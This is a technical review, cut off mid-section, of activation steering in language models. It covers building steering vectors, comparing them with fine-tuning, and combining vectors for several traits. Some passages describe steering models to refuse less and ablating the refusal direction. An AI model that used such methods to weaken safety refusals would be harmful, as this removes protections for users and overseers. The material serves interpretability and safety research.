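# Steering a language model towards several traits at once, and how steering compares with fine-tuning

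## How steering vectors are built, and how fine-tuning differs

Activation steering changes how a large language model behaves by editing its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. An engineer finds a direction in the activations that is associated with a trait, such as honesty, a casual tone or brevity. Adding that direction as the model writes makes the text show more of the trait, and subtracting it makes the text show less. The model's weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training, don't change, and the original behaviour returns as soon as the steering stops.

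Fine-tuning, the older and more common method, changes a model's weights by training it further. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) classifies methods of adapting a model by whether they act on the weights (fine-tuning), the input (prompting) or the internal activations (steering). Most work on steering has dealt with a single trait, but people often want several at once, such as caution and concision in the same answer, and many of them could fine-tune instead. It therefore matters how vectors for different traits interact, and whether steering changes behaviour as much and as reliably as fine-tuning does. Both depend partly on how people build the vectors.

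### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it and repeats the process. Internally, the model represents each token as a list of numbers. The list has 1,600 numbers in GPT-2-XL, a small model used in early steering experiments, and 4,096 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama models common in recent experiments.

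The list passes through a stack of layers, a few dozen in models of this size. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token's numbers separately. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) describes a layer as taking the current list, computing something from it and adding the result back to the list. The running total is called the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is called an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into probabilities for the next token.

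An activation is therefore a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Steering relies on the linear representation hypothesis, a conjecture that many traits correspond to directions in this space. Ostermann and colleagues argue that steering needs only enough approximate structure for a push along a direction to shift behaviour predictably, so the hypothesis need not hold exactly or everywhere. Each layer takes its input from the stream, so a vector added at layer 13 also changes what all the later layers compute.

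### Building a vector from contrast pairs

*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) introduced Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), the standard way to build steering vectors. Many later papers cite it as Rimsky et al., 2024, after the first author's former surname. CAA starts from multiple-choice questions with two answers, one of which shows the trait. One question used to measure corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, is whether the model consents to a change that would make it speak in more slang, with (A) for yes and (B) for no.

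Each question yields a contrast pair: two copies of the same text, one ending in the letter of the answer that shows the trait and the other ending in the opposite letter. The researcher runs both copies through the model, records the activation at the letter at one chosen layer, and subtracts the negative from the positive. Averaging these differences over N pairs gives the steering vector:

v = (1/N) Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

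This equals the mean of the positive activations minus the mean of the negative ones, hence the name difference in means. When the model later writes an answer, the researcher replaces the activation h at that layer with

h' = h + αv

where α is the steering strength. A negative α suppresses the trait.

Suppose activations had two numbers instead of 4,096, and the positive examples gave (3,1) and (5,1) while the negative examples gave (1,0) and (1,2). The positives average (4,1) and the negatives average (1,1), so the steering vector is the difference, (3,0). At α = 0.5, steering moves an activation of (1,1) to (2.5,1). This raises the first number, whose average differs between the two groups, and leaves the second unchanged.

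The second number stays the same because averaging cancels the changes in it. The first pair alone gives (3,1) − (1,0) = (2,1), and the second gives (5,1) − (1,2) = (4,−1). The second number rises by 1 in the first pair and falls by 1 in the second, so the average of the two differences is again (3,0). As more pairs are added, averaging also tends to cancel whatever else varies independently of the trait, such as a question's subject or wording.

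Averaging over more pairs does not remove a flaw that all the pairs share. Suppose every positive example is also longer than its negative partner, and the extra length raises the second number by 2. The positives become (3,3) and (5,3), and the vector becomes (3,2). A thousand more pairs of the same kind would give the same vector and make us more confident in it. Steering along it would lengthen the answers as well as strengthen the trait, and we could not detect the problem from the arithmetic alone.

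CAA's format could have a flaw of this type. Panickssery and colleagues note that activations at an "A" always separate from those at a "B", whatever the question. If (A) were always the answer that showed the trait, the vector would partly represent the letter. Larger datasets have subtler versions of this flaw. For *AxBench*, a benchmark that tests steering on hundreds of concepts, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini write the positive examples and took the negative ones from the model they meant to steer. Any consistent difference in how the two models write then enters the average along with the concept.

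Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, tested how much this contamination can harm steering. For ten AxBench concepts, they built two training sets of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from a single topic cluster. They used a close relative of difference in means, subtracting the average of all the concepts' means from the target concept's mean. With the skewed data, the vector pointed mostly at the topic, reaching a cosine similarity of 0.849 to the topic direction, and the steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306 on a scale from 0 to 2. Removing the topic component brought the score back to 0.583, which is good evidence that the contamination caused the loss. Their own filter, which did not use the topic labels, reached 0.543. Because the skew was extreme and deliberate, the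 size of the drop is a poor guide to the effect in ordinary datasets, but the mechanism is the same as in the two-number example.

### Origins, and other ways to get a direction

The main parts of the method were developed in 2023. Earlier researchers had found each steering vector through a separate search by gradient descent, the trial-and-adjust procedure also used to train models. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) showed in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* that subtraction was enough. They ran the single words "Love" and "Hate" through a model, subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love", and added the result while the model continued a prompt. The model had previously completed "I hate you because" with an insult, but now it continued with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever." Their method needs only one pair of prompts.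 In the example above, one pair would have given (2,1) instead of (3,0), and Panickssery and colleagues used hundreds of pairs to remove that kind of noise.

Li and colleagues worked on truthfulness at about the same time. They steered only selected attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention part of a layer. They also compared two ways of choosing the direction. The first used a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns to tell true answers from false ones by their activations. Its learned weights define the direction that best separates the two groups. The second used the difference in means. They tested the model on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and scored it by multiplying the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones. The unsteered LLaMA-7B model scored 30.5%. It scored 31.2% with a random direction, 34.8%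 with the probe direction and 42.3% with the difference in means, so the direction that best separates two groups is evidently not always the best one for steering.

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) mostly used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, on the differences between paired activations. This direction can miss the trait, which is what the differences have in common. In the toy example, the differences (2,1) and (4,−1) vary most along (1,−1), but the trait direction is (1,0). For traits that describe how a model acts, such as honesty, Zou and colleagues flip the sign of every second difference before the analysis. The differences are then (−2,−1) and (4,−1), which vary most along (1,0). Difference in means doesn't need this step. In the comparison by Xenos and colleagues, it also did better than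 a leading-component direction on personality traits and emotions in all three models they tried (for example, 75.2 against 68.8 out of 100 for personality in Llama 3.1 8B).

Steering directions can also be found without labelled pairs. Sparse autoencoders are networks that learn to break activations down into a large dictionary of candidate features, and a user can pick one feature and steer with it. Wu and colleagues found sparse autoencoders less effective for steering than difference in means.

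A direction can also serve for removal. Directional ablation takes out of each activation whatever component it has along v:

h' = h − (h·v / ‖v‖²) v

With v = (3,0), ablation turns both (1,1) and (4,1) into (0,1). *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) credits the technique to Arditi and colleagues (2024) and describes it as turning the activation until it is at a right angle to the trait direction. Addition at α = 0.5 instead sends (1,1) to (2.5,1) and (4,1) to (5.5,1), so an activation that lacks the trait gets the same push as one that already has plenty. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) counts this among the main limits of CAA, since the resulting behaviour depends on the starting point as well as on α.

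### Layer, position and strength

Building a steering vector requires choosing a layer. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer and found the largest effects around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter version. Very early layers may do poorly because their activations don't yet separate positive examples from negative ones. For refusal, the two groups overlap at layer 9 of the smaller model and separate suddenly at layer 10. The best layer varies, though. When Turner and colleagues steered GPT-2-XL towards talk of weddings, the effect appeared at the first layer, peaked at layer 6 and then declined.

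Researchers choose which token positions to record activations from and which to add the steering vector to. Many record at the last token because attention has by then gathered information from all the earlier tokens, which is the reason given in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025). Xenos and colleagues instead average over all the tokens of the prompt. Panickssery and colleagues add the vector at every position after the user's prompt but not within it, while the *Scaling laws* experiments add it at every position.

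The strength α is the setting people adjust most, but its values are hard to compare between papers because papers use different scaling rules. Panickssery and colleagues multiply the raw mean difference by numbers such as 2 and −2. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) first scales each vector to length 1. Li and colleagues measure the push in standard deviations of the activations along the direction, and settled on 15. Xenos and colleagues set the push as a fraction of the length of each token's activation. In the toy example, α = 0.5 with the raw vector (3,0) gives the same intervention as α = 1.5 with the unit vector (1,0).

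Increasing the steering strength, α, strengthens a trait only up to a point. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with a typical current recipe. For each behaviour, they used 5 prompts that call for it, 5 that call for its opposite, 20 questions with each prompt, and activations from layer 15. Averaged across 50 behaviours, the trait score peaked at low to moderate values of α and then fell, while coherence dropped throughout.

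### What fine-tuning changes

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example answers. For each prompt x and example answer y, training lowers the loss −Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), which is large when the model gives the next token of the example a low probability. Gradient descent computes how each weight affects the loss and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned on the same multiple-choice questions that they used to build their vectors. Building a vector needs only forward passes, in which the model processes text, while fine-tuning also needs backward passes to compute each weight's effect on the loss. Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples took 10 minutes on two GPUs, while building a vector took under 5 minutes on one. Fine-tuning also changes more than the intended behaviour. Li and colleagues found that SFT on truthful answers alone pushed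 the model far from its normal predictions, so they had to alternate it with training on ordinary web text to limit the change.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) learns from comparisons instead of from model answers to copy. Each item is a prompt with a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋. The older approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first trains a separate reward model on such comparisons and then trains the language model to earn high rewards. Rafailov and colleagues removed the separate reward model in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the derivation. If a model π maximises a reward r while paying a penalty, of weight β, for straying from a fixed reference model π_ref, then its best answer probabilities are proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r/β). Solving for r gives β log(π/π_ref) plus a term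 that depends only on the prompt. That term drops out when one compares two answers to the same prompt, and what remains is the loss

−log σ( β log[π(y₊)/π_ref(y₊)] − β log[π(y₋)/π_ref(y₋)] )

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. At the start of training π equals π_ref, both logarithms are 0, and σ gives 0.5. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, then at β = 1 it gives 0.8. The reference model works as an anchor, because only changes relative to it count.

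LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, limits which numbers training may change, and people combine it with either SFT or DPO, which set the goal of training. Hu and colleagues, in *LoRA* (2021), freeze every weight matrix W and learn an addition to it, W + BA, where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries. At rank 8, the setting in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), B and A together have 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 entries, or 0.4% as many. LoRA is still fine-tuning because it changes the weights that act on each token. The resulting change to an activation depends on what that activation was, whereas a plain steering vector adds the same thing every time.

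Steering and fine-tuning are less distinct than they sound. Li and colleagues' intervention adds one constant vector per layer, so they could write it into the model's bias terms, which are constants that a layer adds anyway. This edits the model permanently without training it.

### Three things that go by the name of steering

Papers use "steering" for methods that involve quite different amounts of training. CAA, directional ablation and ORBIT are training-free. These methods compute both the vectors and the rule for applying them from recorded activations. A training-free method can still adapt to its input. For example, ORBIT sets the steering strength for each token with a gate, a fixed formula based on how far the token's activation points away from the trait.

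Learned steering keeps the model's weights frozen and uses gradient descent to fit the vectors or the gates. The simplest case is the supervised steering vector in Wu and colleagues' benchmark. It has the form h + w, like CAA, but w is trained by minimising the same loss as SFT. A vector from a linear probe also counts as learned, because the probe is trained. *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduces MAT-STEER, which learns a vector θₜ and a gate Gₜ(h) = σ(wₜh + bₜ) for each trait t, and adds Σ Gₜ(h)θₜ to the activation. With 4,096 dimensions, this requires 8,193 trained numbers per trait.

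Trained adapters also keep the weights frozen, but they replace the vector with a small function of the activation. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, write this as h' = h + δh, where δh may be W₂φ(W₁h), with two thin matrices and a nonlinearity φ between them. At rank 8 and width 4,096, the adapter has 65,536 trained numbers per layer, the same as LoRA on one square matrix of that width. It is hard to distinguish this from parameter-efficient fine-tuning except by where the change is applied, and papers label it differently. *ReFT* (2024) presents its adapter method as a new approach to fine-tuning, while Adila and colleagues, and Ostermann and colleagues, list the same method under steering.

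Whether steering can replace fine-tuning therefore depends on which of these methods is used. Adila and colleagues report accuracy close to full fine-tuning, but they tested trained adapters. Nguyen and colleagues used learned vectors and gates to beat SFT and DPO on three question-answering datasets. Wu and colleagues found that difference in means fell behind fine-tuning, and that only a vector trained partly on the SFT loss came close to it. These findings can all be right, but the favourable ones aren't evidence about vectors made by subtracting one average from another.

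## The view that separately built vectors can simply be added

Once an engineer has a steering vector for each of several traits, the simplest way to get all the traits at once is to add all the vectors:

h' = h + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₖvₖ

If separately built vectors can simply be added, an engineer can build each one once and reuse it in any combination. Ten traits allow 1,023 combinations, and fine-tuning a separate model for each would take as many training runs. Learned ways of combining vectors are also less flexible than addition. Ghasemi and colleagues point out that adding or swapping a single trait means collecting new labelled data and training again. With plain addition, a new trait requires computing one more difference in means.

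Some of the most encouraging results concern personality. In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built ten vectors, one for each end of the five dimensions psychologists commonly use to describe personality (the Big Five), such as "outgoing" and "solitary" for extraversion. They steered a model with sums and differences of these vectors, gave it scenarios adapted from a 44-item personality questionnaire, and had a second model grade the answers. Adding the "outgoing" and "compassionate" vectors produced high scores for both extraversion and agreeableness. Subtracting the "compassionate" vector from the "outgoing" one kept extraversion high and lowered agreeableness.

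The subtraction is more convincing than the addition. On a separate test without steering, the model already scored 90.8 out of 100 for compassion, against 45.4 for being outgoing, so the sum effectively had to raise only one trait. Feng and colleagues describe their vectors as approximately orthogonal (perpendicular), which would keep one vector from pushing along another, but their measurements show some overlap. Opposite ends of a dimension point strongly against each other, as expected, and "nervous" also overlaps with "careless". They report that the side effects of such overlaps remain predictable.

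### Three kinds of conflict

Vectors for compatible traits can point in partly opposite directions. Ghasemi and colleagues built vectors for five conversational tones in Llama 3.2 3B, using a collection of prompts called ToneBank. At layer 14, the vectors for "concise" and "expert" had a cosine similarity of −0.45, so adding them partly cancels both. A specialist can easily write a sentence that is both concise and expert, and Ghasemi and colleagues call such traits "geometrically antagonistic but jointly realizable". The opposition may come from the contrast examples, since expert answers tend to be long.

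Other traits can conflict even if their vectors are nearly perpendicular. Cosine similarity compares two directions at one layer. It doesn't measure how later layers process the two changes, and both traits have to appear in the same words. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of making a model more helpful while making it less toxic. If a user asks for a cruel joke about a colleague, an answer that is more helpful, in the narrow sense of doing what the user asked, is also more toxic. On most other requests, the two aims are compatible. The angle between two fixed vectors is the same for every prompt, so it can't show which prompts will cause this kind of conflict.

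Some traits also can't be combined by any method. An answer can't be entirely in lowercase and entirely in capitals, or only in German and only in French, so failures on such pairs shouldn't count against addition. It isn't always clear which traits are incompatible, though. When Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) chose traits for a large test of pairs in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, they expected somber and humorous to clash, but an answer can be both, as in gallows humour.

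### What survives in a sum

How much of each push survives addition depends on the lengths of the vectors and the angle between them. Let a₁ and a₂ be the lengths of two vectors after multiplying by their steering strengths, and let c be their cosine similarity. Measured along each trait's own direction, the sum gives:

push on trait 1 = a₁ + c·a₂

push on trait 2 = a₂ + c·a₁

Alone, each trait would get a push equal to the length of its own vector.

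| Length of vector 1 | Length of vector 2 | Cosine similarity | Push on trait 1 | Push on trait 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.46 | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.45 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 2.8 | 1 | 0 | 2.8 | 1 |
| 2.8 | 1 | −0.45 | 2.35 | −0.26 |

When two vectors have equal lengths and a cosine of −0.45, adding them leaves each trait with 0.55 of the push it would get alone. If the first vector is 2.8 times as long as the second, the second trait gets 1 − 0.45 × 2.8 = −0.26 of that push, so the combined steering moves the model away from the trait. At this angle, the reversal begins once one vector is about 2.2 times as long as the other. A positive cosine increases the push on both traits. The casual and empathetic tones had a cosine of 0.46, so adding their vectors at full strength would give each trait almost 50% more push than intended.

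The last row is only an illustration, because it combines two figures that Ghasemi and colleagues measured in different settings in Llama 3.2 3B. The −0.45 is for the concise and expert tones at layer 14. The 2.8 is the ratio between the longest and shortest vectors at layer 7 for another set of traits, which includes humour, empathy and sycophancy. At layer 14 the ratio for that set was only 1.4, and at the same angle this would leave the weaker trait a push of 0.37.

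A long vector can weaken the push towards a second trait even when the two vectors are at right angles. In the fourth row, the second trait still gets its full push of 1, but the sum has a length of 2.97. If the text stays coherent only up to a total length of 1, the engineer has to divide both vectors by about three, which reduces the second push to 0.34.

Dividing each vector by its own length, or normalising it, prevents this kind of dominance, because every vector then enters the sum at the strength the engineer gives it. But normalising doesn't change the angle between vectors, so two normalised vectors with a cosine of −0.45, each added at strength 1, still produce a push of only 0.55 along each, instead of 1. Raising both strengths to 1.82 would restore the full pushes, but the sum would be 1.91 long, against 1.41 for a perpendicular pair, so the same two pushes would disturb the activation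 more. Raising only the first strength, from 1 to 2, would cut the push on the second trait from 0.55 to 0.10. Each strength therefore depends on the others, and Ghasemi and colleagues argue that tuning them becomes a combinatorial problem. This makes reusable vectors somewhat less appealing, because strengths that suit one combination may not suit another.

Vectors of equal length don't necessarily have equal effects on the text either. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) combined vectors for writing styles, such as an informal tone or the use of similes. One trait often outweighed the other, and this seemed more common with normalised vectors. They attribute this to some traits needing stronger steering than others. Tuning each vector's strength separately, instead of using one strength for all, allows for this difference.

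Choosing a better layer may help with a particular pair, but Ghasemi and colleagues found no layer that was safe in general. The vectors for the same two tones could be nearly perpendicular at one layer and strongly opposed at another, and which vector in a set was longest also varied by layer.

### One merged vector, or one vector per layer

Van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024) ran an early test of addition in *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*. They used Llama 2 7B Chat and five traits: agreeableness, opposition to immigration, political sycophancy, wealth seeking, and myopia (preferring a smaller reward now to a larger one later). For each trait, they built a CAA vector from 500 two-option questions and measured how often the steered model chose the answer that showed the trait. They then merged the five vectors into one in eight ways. They summed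 or averaged the vectors, with or without the strengths that had worked best for each trait alone, and added or subtracted the result.

They describe merging as "largely unsuccessful". At layer 15, only myopia moved substantially in the intended direction. No merged vector kept a substantial effect on wealth seeking. Opposition to immigration generally fell when they added the merged vector and rose when they subtracted it, the reverse of what they wanted. Sycophancy hardly moved, but its vector had not worked alone either, so that result doesn't show whether merging works.

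However, the ineffective sycophancy vector may have made the combined steering worse. Separate tuning had given it a strength of 5 for subtraction, compared with 1 for myopia. When van der Weij and colleagues subtracted the weighted sum, myopia rose above its unsteered level instead of falling. The heavily weighted sycophancy vector plausibly overwhelmed the others, but the strengths alone can't confirm this because the vectors' raw lengths and the angles between them also matter.

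Keeping the vectors separate and adding one at each of layers 11 to 15, all with the same multiplier, gave better results. Myopia and wealth seeking then moved about as much as they had with a single vector. The effects on agreeableness and opposition to immigration were smaller and unstable, and at low strengths agreeableness moved the wrong way. The model's general ability declined slightly. At multipliers of 1 and −1, its accuracy in predicting the next token of ordinary text and code fell by a couple of percentage points. The method was a partial success, working for two of the four traits that could work, in a test on one model with multiple-choice answers.

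It isn't obvious why adding vectors at separate layers should help, since a vector added at layer 11 is still in the residual stream at layer 15 unless the layers in between cancel it. Separate placement does let the engineer add each vector at the layer where it works best, but *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) describes a problem it creates. The researcher finds the second direction using activations from an unsteered model. By the time the second vector acts, the first has already shifted those activations and the layers in between have processed the shift, so the second direction may no longer match its trait. Van der Weij and colleagues had expected this kind of interaction and found it less harmful than merging.

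Subbiah and colleagues got a less favourable result for separate layers when they steered pairs of style traits in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On Llama, applying the two vectors at separate layers gave an average trait score of 53.0 out of 100 and a coherence score of 47.7. Averaging the normalised vectors and adding the result at layer 20 gave a similar trait score, 49.2, but a coherence score of 87.6. On Qwen, averaging the vectors scored higher on both. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because each vector in the separate-layer runs kept the full strength tuned for use on its own, so the combined steering was probably stronger. That extra strength, rather than the use of two layers, may explain some of the incoherence.

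Two other experiments had more success. In the first, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (*Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, 2025) steered Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, towards two instructions at once, adding each vector at its own best layer. One pair of instructions was a format, such as JSON or bullet points, and a length limit. The other was lowercase text and avoiding a particular word. The model followed both instructions in each pair better, whether or not the prompt also stated them. The instructions in each pair were compatible, and Stolfo and colleagues expect conflicting ones to be harder to combine.

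Their way of setting the strength may have helped. For format instructions they calculate it afresh for each activation h:

α = z̄ − h·u

Here u is the normalised vector and z̄ is the average component along u when the prompt contains the instruction. The formula adds nothing to an activation that has already reached this average, and it adds more if an earlier vector has moved the activation backwards along u. That should prevent some of the cancellation in the table, although Stolfo and colleagues did not test this. For length, they set the strength by hand rather than with the formula.

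In the second experiment, *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition* (Scalena, Sarti and Nissim, 2024) combined a target language with either informality or a safety-related trait in Mistral 7B. The paper steered every attention head in every layer, using a separate vector for each step of the answer. The answers generally showed both traits, with little loss of fluency. Worked examples in the prompt were less effective, because the model followed the language of the examples and mostly ignored the other trait.

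The traits needed different strengths, however. Steering towards a language could be quite strong without spoiling the text, provided it faded as the answer went on, but even light steering for formality or informality made the text less fluent. Scalena and colleagues therefore varied the strength from token to token. For each token, they compare the model's probabilities with and without strong steering. A large difference means that steering is still needed, so the strength rises, to a maximum of 2. A small difference usually means that the text already has the trait, so the strength drops towards zero. The strength fell sharply after the first few tokens, because a model that has begun an answer in Italian tends to continue in Italian. This method gave the best balance of control and fluency in most cases. The results also suggest that two vectors seldom need to act at full strength for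 long, which makes them less likely to interfere with each other.

### Language, brevity and refusal in four models

Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, make the strongest recent case for plain addition. They suspected that earlier failures came from badly chosen layers and strengths, and they note that none of the earlier experiments traced its results to a specific cause. They tested Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (14 and 32 billion) with three traits: the language of the answer (nine targets besides English), conciseness, and a weaker tendency to refuse requests.

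All the vectors are normalised differences in means. The German vector contrasts German text with English text, and the conciseness vector contrasts 540 prompts with and without a request to be brief. Kang and colleagues tried four layers and five strengths for each trait alone. They kept settings that were the best or close to it, and reused them unchanged when combining vectors. This is a fair test of whether engineers can tune vectors separately and then combine them.

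Kang and colleagues added the language vector at an early layer and the other two vectors at a shared later layer. When they steered all three traits, they summed two of the vectors at the same layer, so "each at its own best layer" describes the pairs that include language better than it describes the triple.

They score each combination with a harmonic mean, which is the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals. It punishes a method that achieves one trait at the expense of another. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a harmonic mean of 0.25. For language plus conciseness, three scores go in:

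- the share of answers that a language classifier assigns to the target language with more than 95% confidence
- the reduction in length, so that an answer half as long as the baseline scores 0.5
- relevance and coherence, as judged by another model

The comparison is with prompting, where the same demands appear as plain instructions at the end of the prompt.

Steering for language and the refusal-related trait together beat prompting on average in all four models. Steering for all three traits did too, but the results varied more between languages. Steering for language and conciseness generally did worse than prompting on average, and its results also varied more between languages. Llama 8B did worst on this pair and Qwen 14B did best.

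Steering's two wins are less impressive because the prompting baseline was weak. Kang and colleagues mention that the prompted models often refused, which by itself lowers a score that depends on not refusing. Steering lost on language plus conciseness, the only combination where refusals did not lower prompting's score. That combination is also the closest to what an ordinary user might want.

Even a success on that pair can be modest. In one that Kang and colleagues present, Llama 8B was asked how vaccinations protect individuals and communities and what herd immunity is. The steered model answered in German that vaccines protect against infection and that no infection means no illness and no pain. The answer is short and in the right language, but it leaves out herd immunity and contains two grammatical errors.

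Still, the experiment goes further than earlier work by showing that separately tuned vectors can often work together without retuning, across two model families and a wide range of sizes.

### Whether the angle predicts success

Kang and colleagues conjecture that perpendicular vectors combine well and that cosine similarity may be a good predictor of success. The language vectors are almost exactly perpendicular to the refusal-related vector, and combining them beat prompting. Combining language and conciseness, whose vectors overlap slightly in late layers, was less reliable. Results within a single model, Qwen 32B, also lend some support, since adding the refusal-related vector lowered the scores only for German and Russian, the two languages whose vectors have the highest late-layer cosine similarity to it.

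Three traits are too few to settle the matter. They make three possible pairs, and Kang and colleagues steered only two of those pairs, so any property on which the two differ could seem to predict the result. The difference in baselines is an obvious rival explanation, since models are good at following a request to be brief and often refuse the other kind of request. All the cosines are also close to zero, so the experiment can't show what happens when two vectors overlap strongly.

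The overlap is also in the wrong layers, because it appears late in the model, while all three vectors were added in the first half, where language and conciseness are close to perpendicular. Vectors added early could still interfere with each other in later layers, but the late-layer cosine describes vectors that nobody added. Kang and colleagues also found that the overlap is higher for languages that need more tokens to write, and suggest that it may partly reflect text length. Length could affect the conciseness score directly. If the baseline answer is in English, the same content scores as less concise in a language that needs more tokens, which would help to explain the variation between languages without any role for the angle.

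Zeng and colleagues ran a much broader test, steering Qwen3 8B towards all 171 pairs of 19 traits. The traits included the Big Five, sarcasm, anger and hyperbole. They added both vectors at layer 20 with a strength of 2.5. They called a pair constructive if both traits scored at least 50 out of 100 and neither fell more than 20 points below its best score when steered alone. A pair was dominant if one trait stayed at 50 or above while the other fell by more than 20 points, and destructive if both fell by more than 20.

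| Outcome | Pairs | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Constructive | 64 | 0.13 |
| Dominant | 67 | −0.02 |
| Destructive | 40 | 0.24 |

The dominant pairs, rather than the constructive ones, have the average cosine closest to zero, which suggests that being perpendicular isn't enough for two vectors to add constructively. This evidence isn't decisive, because large positive and negative cosines within a group can average out to near zero, and Zeng and colleagues did not normalise their vectors, so differences in length could explain some of the dominance. The destructive pairs are harder to explain as simple cancellation, since their vectors point the same way more than those of any other group, which ought to strengthen both traits. Perhaps adding two similar vectors at high strength steers the model too far. Bas and Novak found that even a single trait weakens once its steering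 strength passes a certain point, and the destructive pairs include similar traits such as angry and evil.

Subbiah and colleagues made vectors perpendicular by removing from the second vector its component along the first. Compared with steering each trait alone, trait scores still fell by 28.5 points on Qwen and 15.7 on Llama, while averaging the vectors without this correction lowered them by 29.9 and 19.9. The correction applied only to pairs whose traits worked best at the same layer, which dilutes the comparison, but the remaining losses were large.

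In Zeng and colleagues' data, the angle predicted the outcome less well than whether the model already showed one of the traits without steering. None of the 51 pairs that included such a default trait was destructive, partly because a default trait doesn't depend on its vector, so combining vectors can do less harm. The other 120 pairs are a better test of addition because both traits needed steering to appear. Only 35 of them were constructive, while one trait dominated in 45 and both collapsed in 40. Zeng and colleagues used the same high strength for every vector and did not retune any pair, so lower or better-matched strengths might have made more pairs constructive.

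## The view that conflicts can be removed by geometry, without training

When steering vectors cancel each other, the cause may be the way they are combined. Ghasemi and colleagues argue that traits interfere because researchers extract each direction separately and then apply them all together. If so, the conflict depends on the vectors' angles and lengths, and a formula that accounts for every direction at once could remove it without gradient descent and keep the vectors reusable.

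### Giving each trait its own axis

The most direct correction is a change of coordinates, which Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) work out in detail in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*. They write the part of an activation that lies in the span of the steering vectors as z₁u₁ + z₂u₂ + …, where each u is the steering vector for one trait and each z is its coordinate. They then edit the coordinates and convert back, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. With two traits, u₁ is (1,0) and u₂ is (0,1) in the new coordinates, so the traits are perpendicular by construction.

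The benefit is less clear once the activation is converted back to its original form. Suppose two unit vectors have a cosine of −0.45, like those for the concise and expert tones. We can write them as u₁ = (1,0) and u₂ = (−0.45, 0.893). Adding 1 to each coordinate and converting back moves the activation by u₁ + u₂ = (0.55, 0.893), the same as plain addition. The later layers work in the original space, where the two vectors still oppose each other and the activation still moves 0.55 along each.

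Ogasawara and colleagues also propose setting a coordinate to a chosen value instead of adding to it. A value of 1 corresponds to the average of the positive examples and −1 to the average of the negative ones. Unlike with addition, the size of the change depends on the activation, as in the formula Stolfo and colleagues use for format instructions. Changing one trait's coordinate leaves the others unchanged.

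They tested both versions by making a model less sycophantic and warmer at the same time, as one might want in a therapy assistant.

| Steering | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| Less sycophancy only | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| More warmth only | 84.5 | 66.0 |
| Both, by plain addition | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| Both, by adding in the new coordinates | 51.5 | 42.0 |
| Both, by setting the new coordinates | 51.5 | 43.0 |

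The correction recovered 12 or 13 points of warmth without any loss on sycophancy. But warmth still ended almost 20 points below its unsteered level, even though the steering was meant to raise it. Ogasawara and colleagues attribute part of the drop to a real link between the two traits. The result for adding in the new coordinates is odd, because by the algebra above it should match plain addition at the same strengths. Perhaps the strengths were scaled differently in the two runs.

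A stricter correction makes the vectors perpendicular. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) applied this to the Big Five personality traits, which made steering substantially weaker. The paper's explanation is that related traits share some structure that coherent text needs, so removing the overlap removes part of each trait.

Overlapping trait vectors may also interfere with each other less than the angle between them suggests. Feng and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.601 between their "nervous" and "careless" vectors. When they steered with "nervous" alone, carelessness changed only 18% as much as nervousness, so a geometric correction would have had little interference to remove for that pair.

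### Rotating instead of adding

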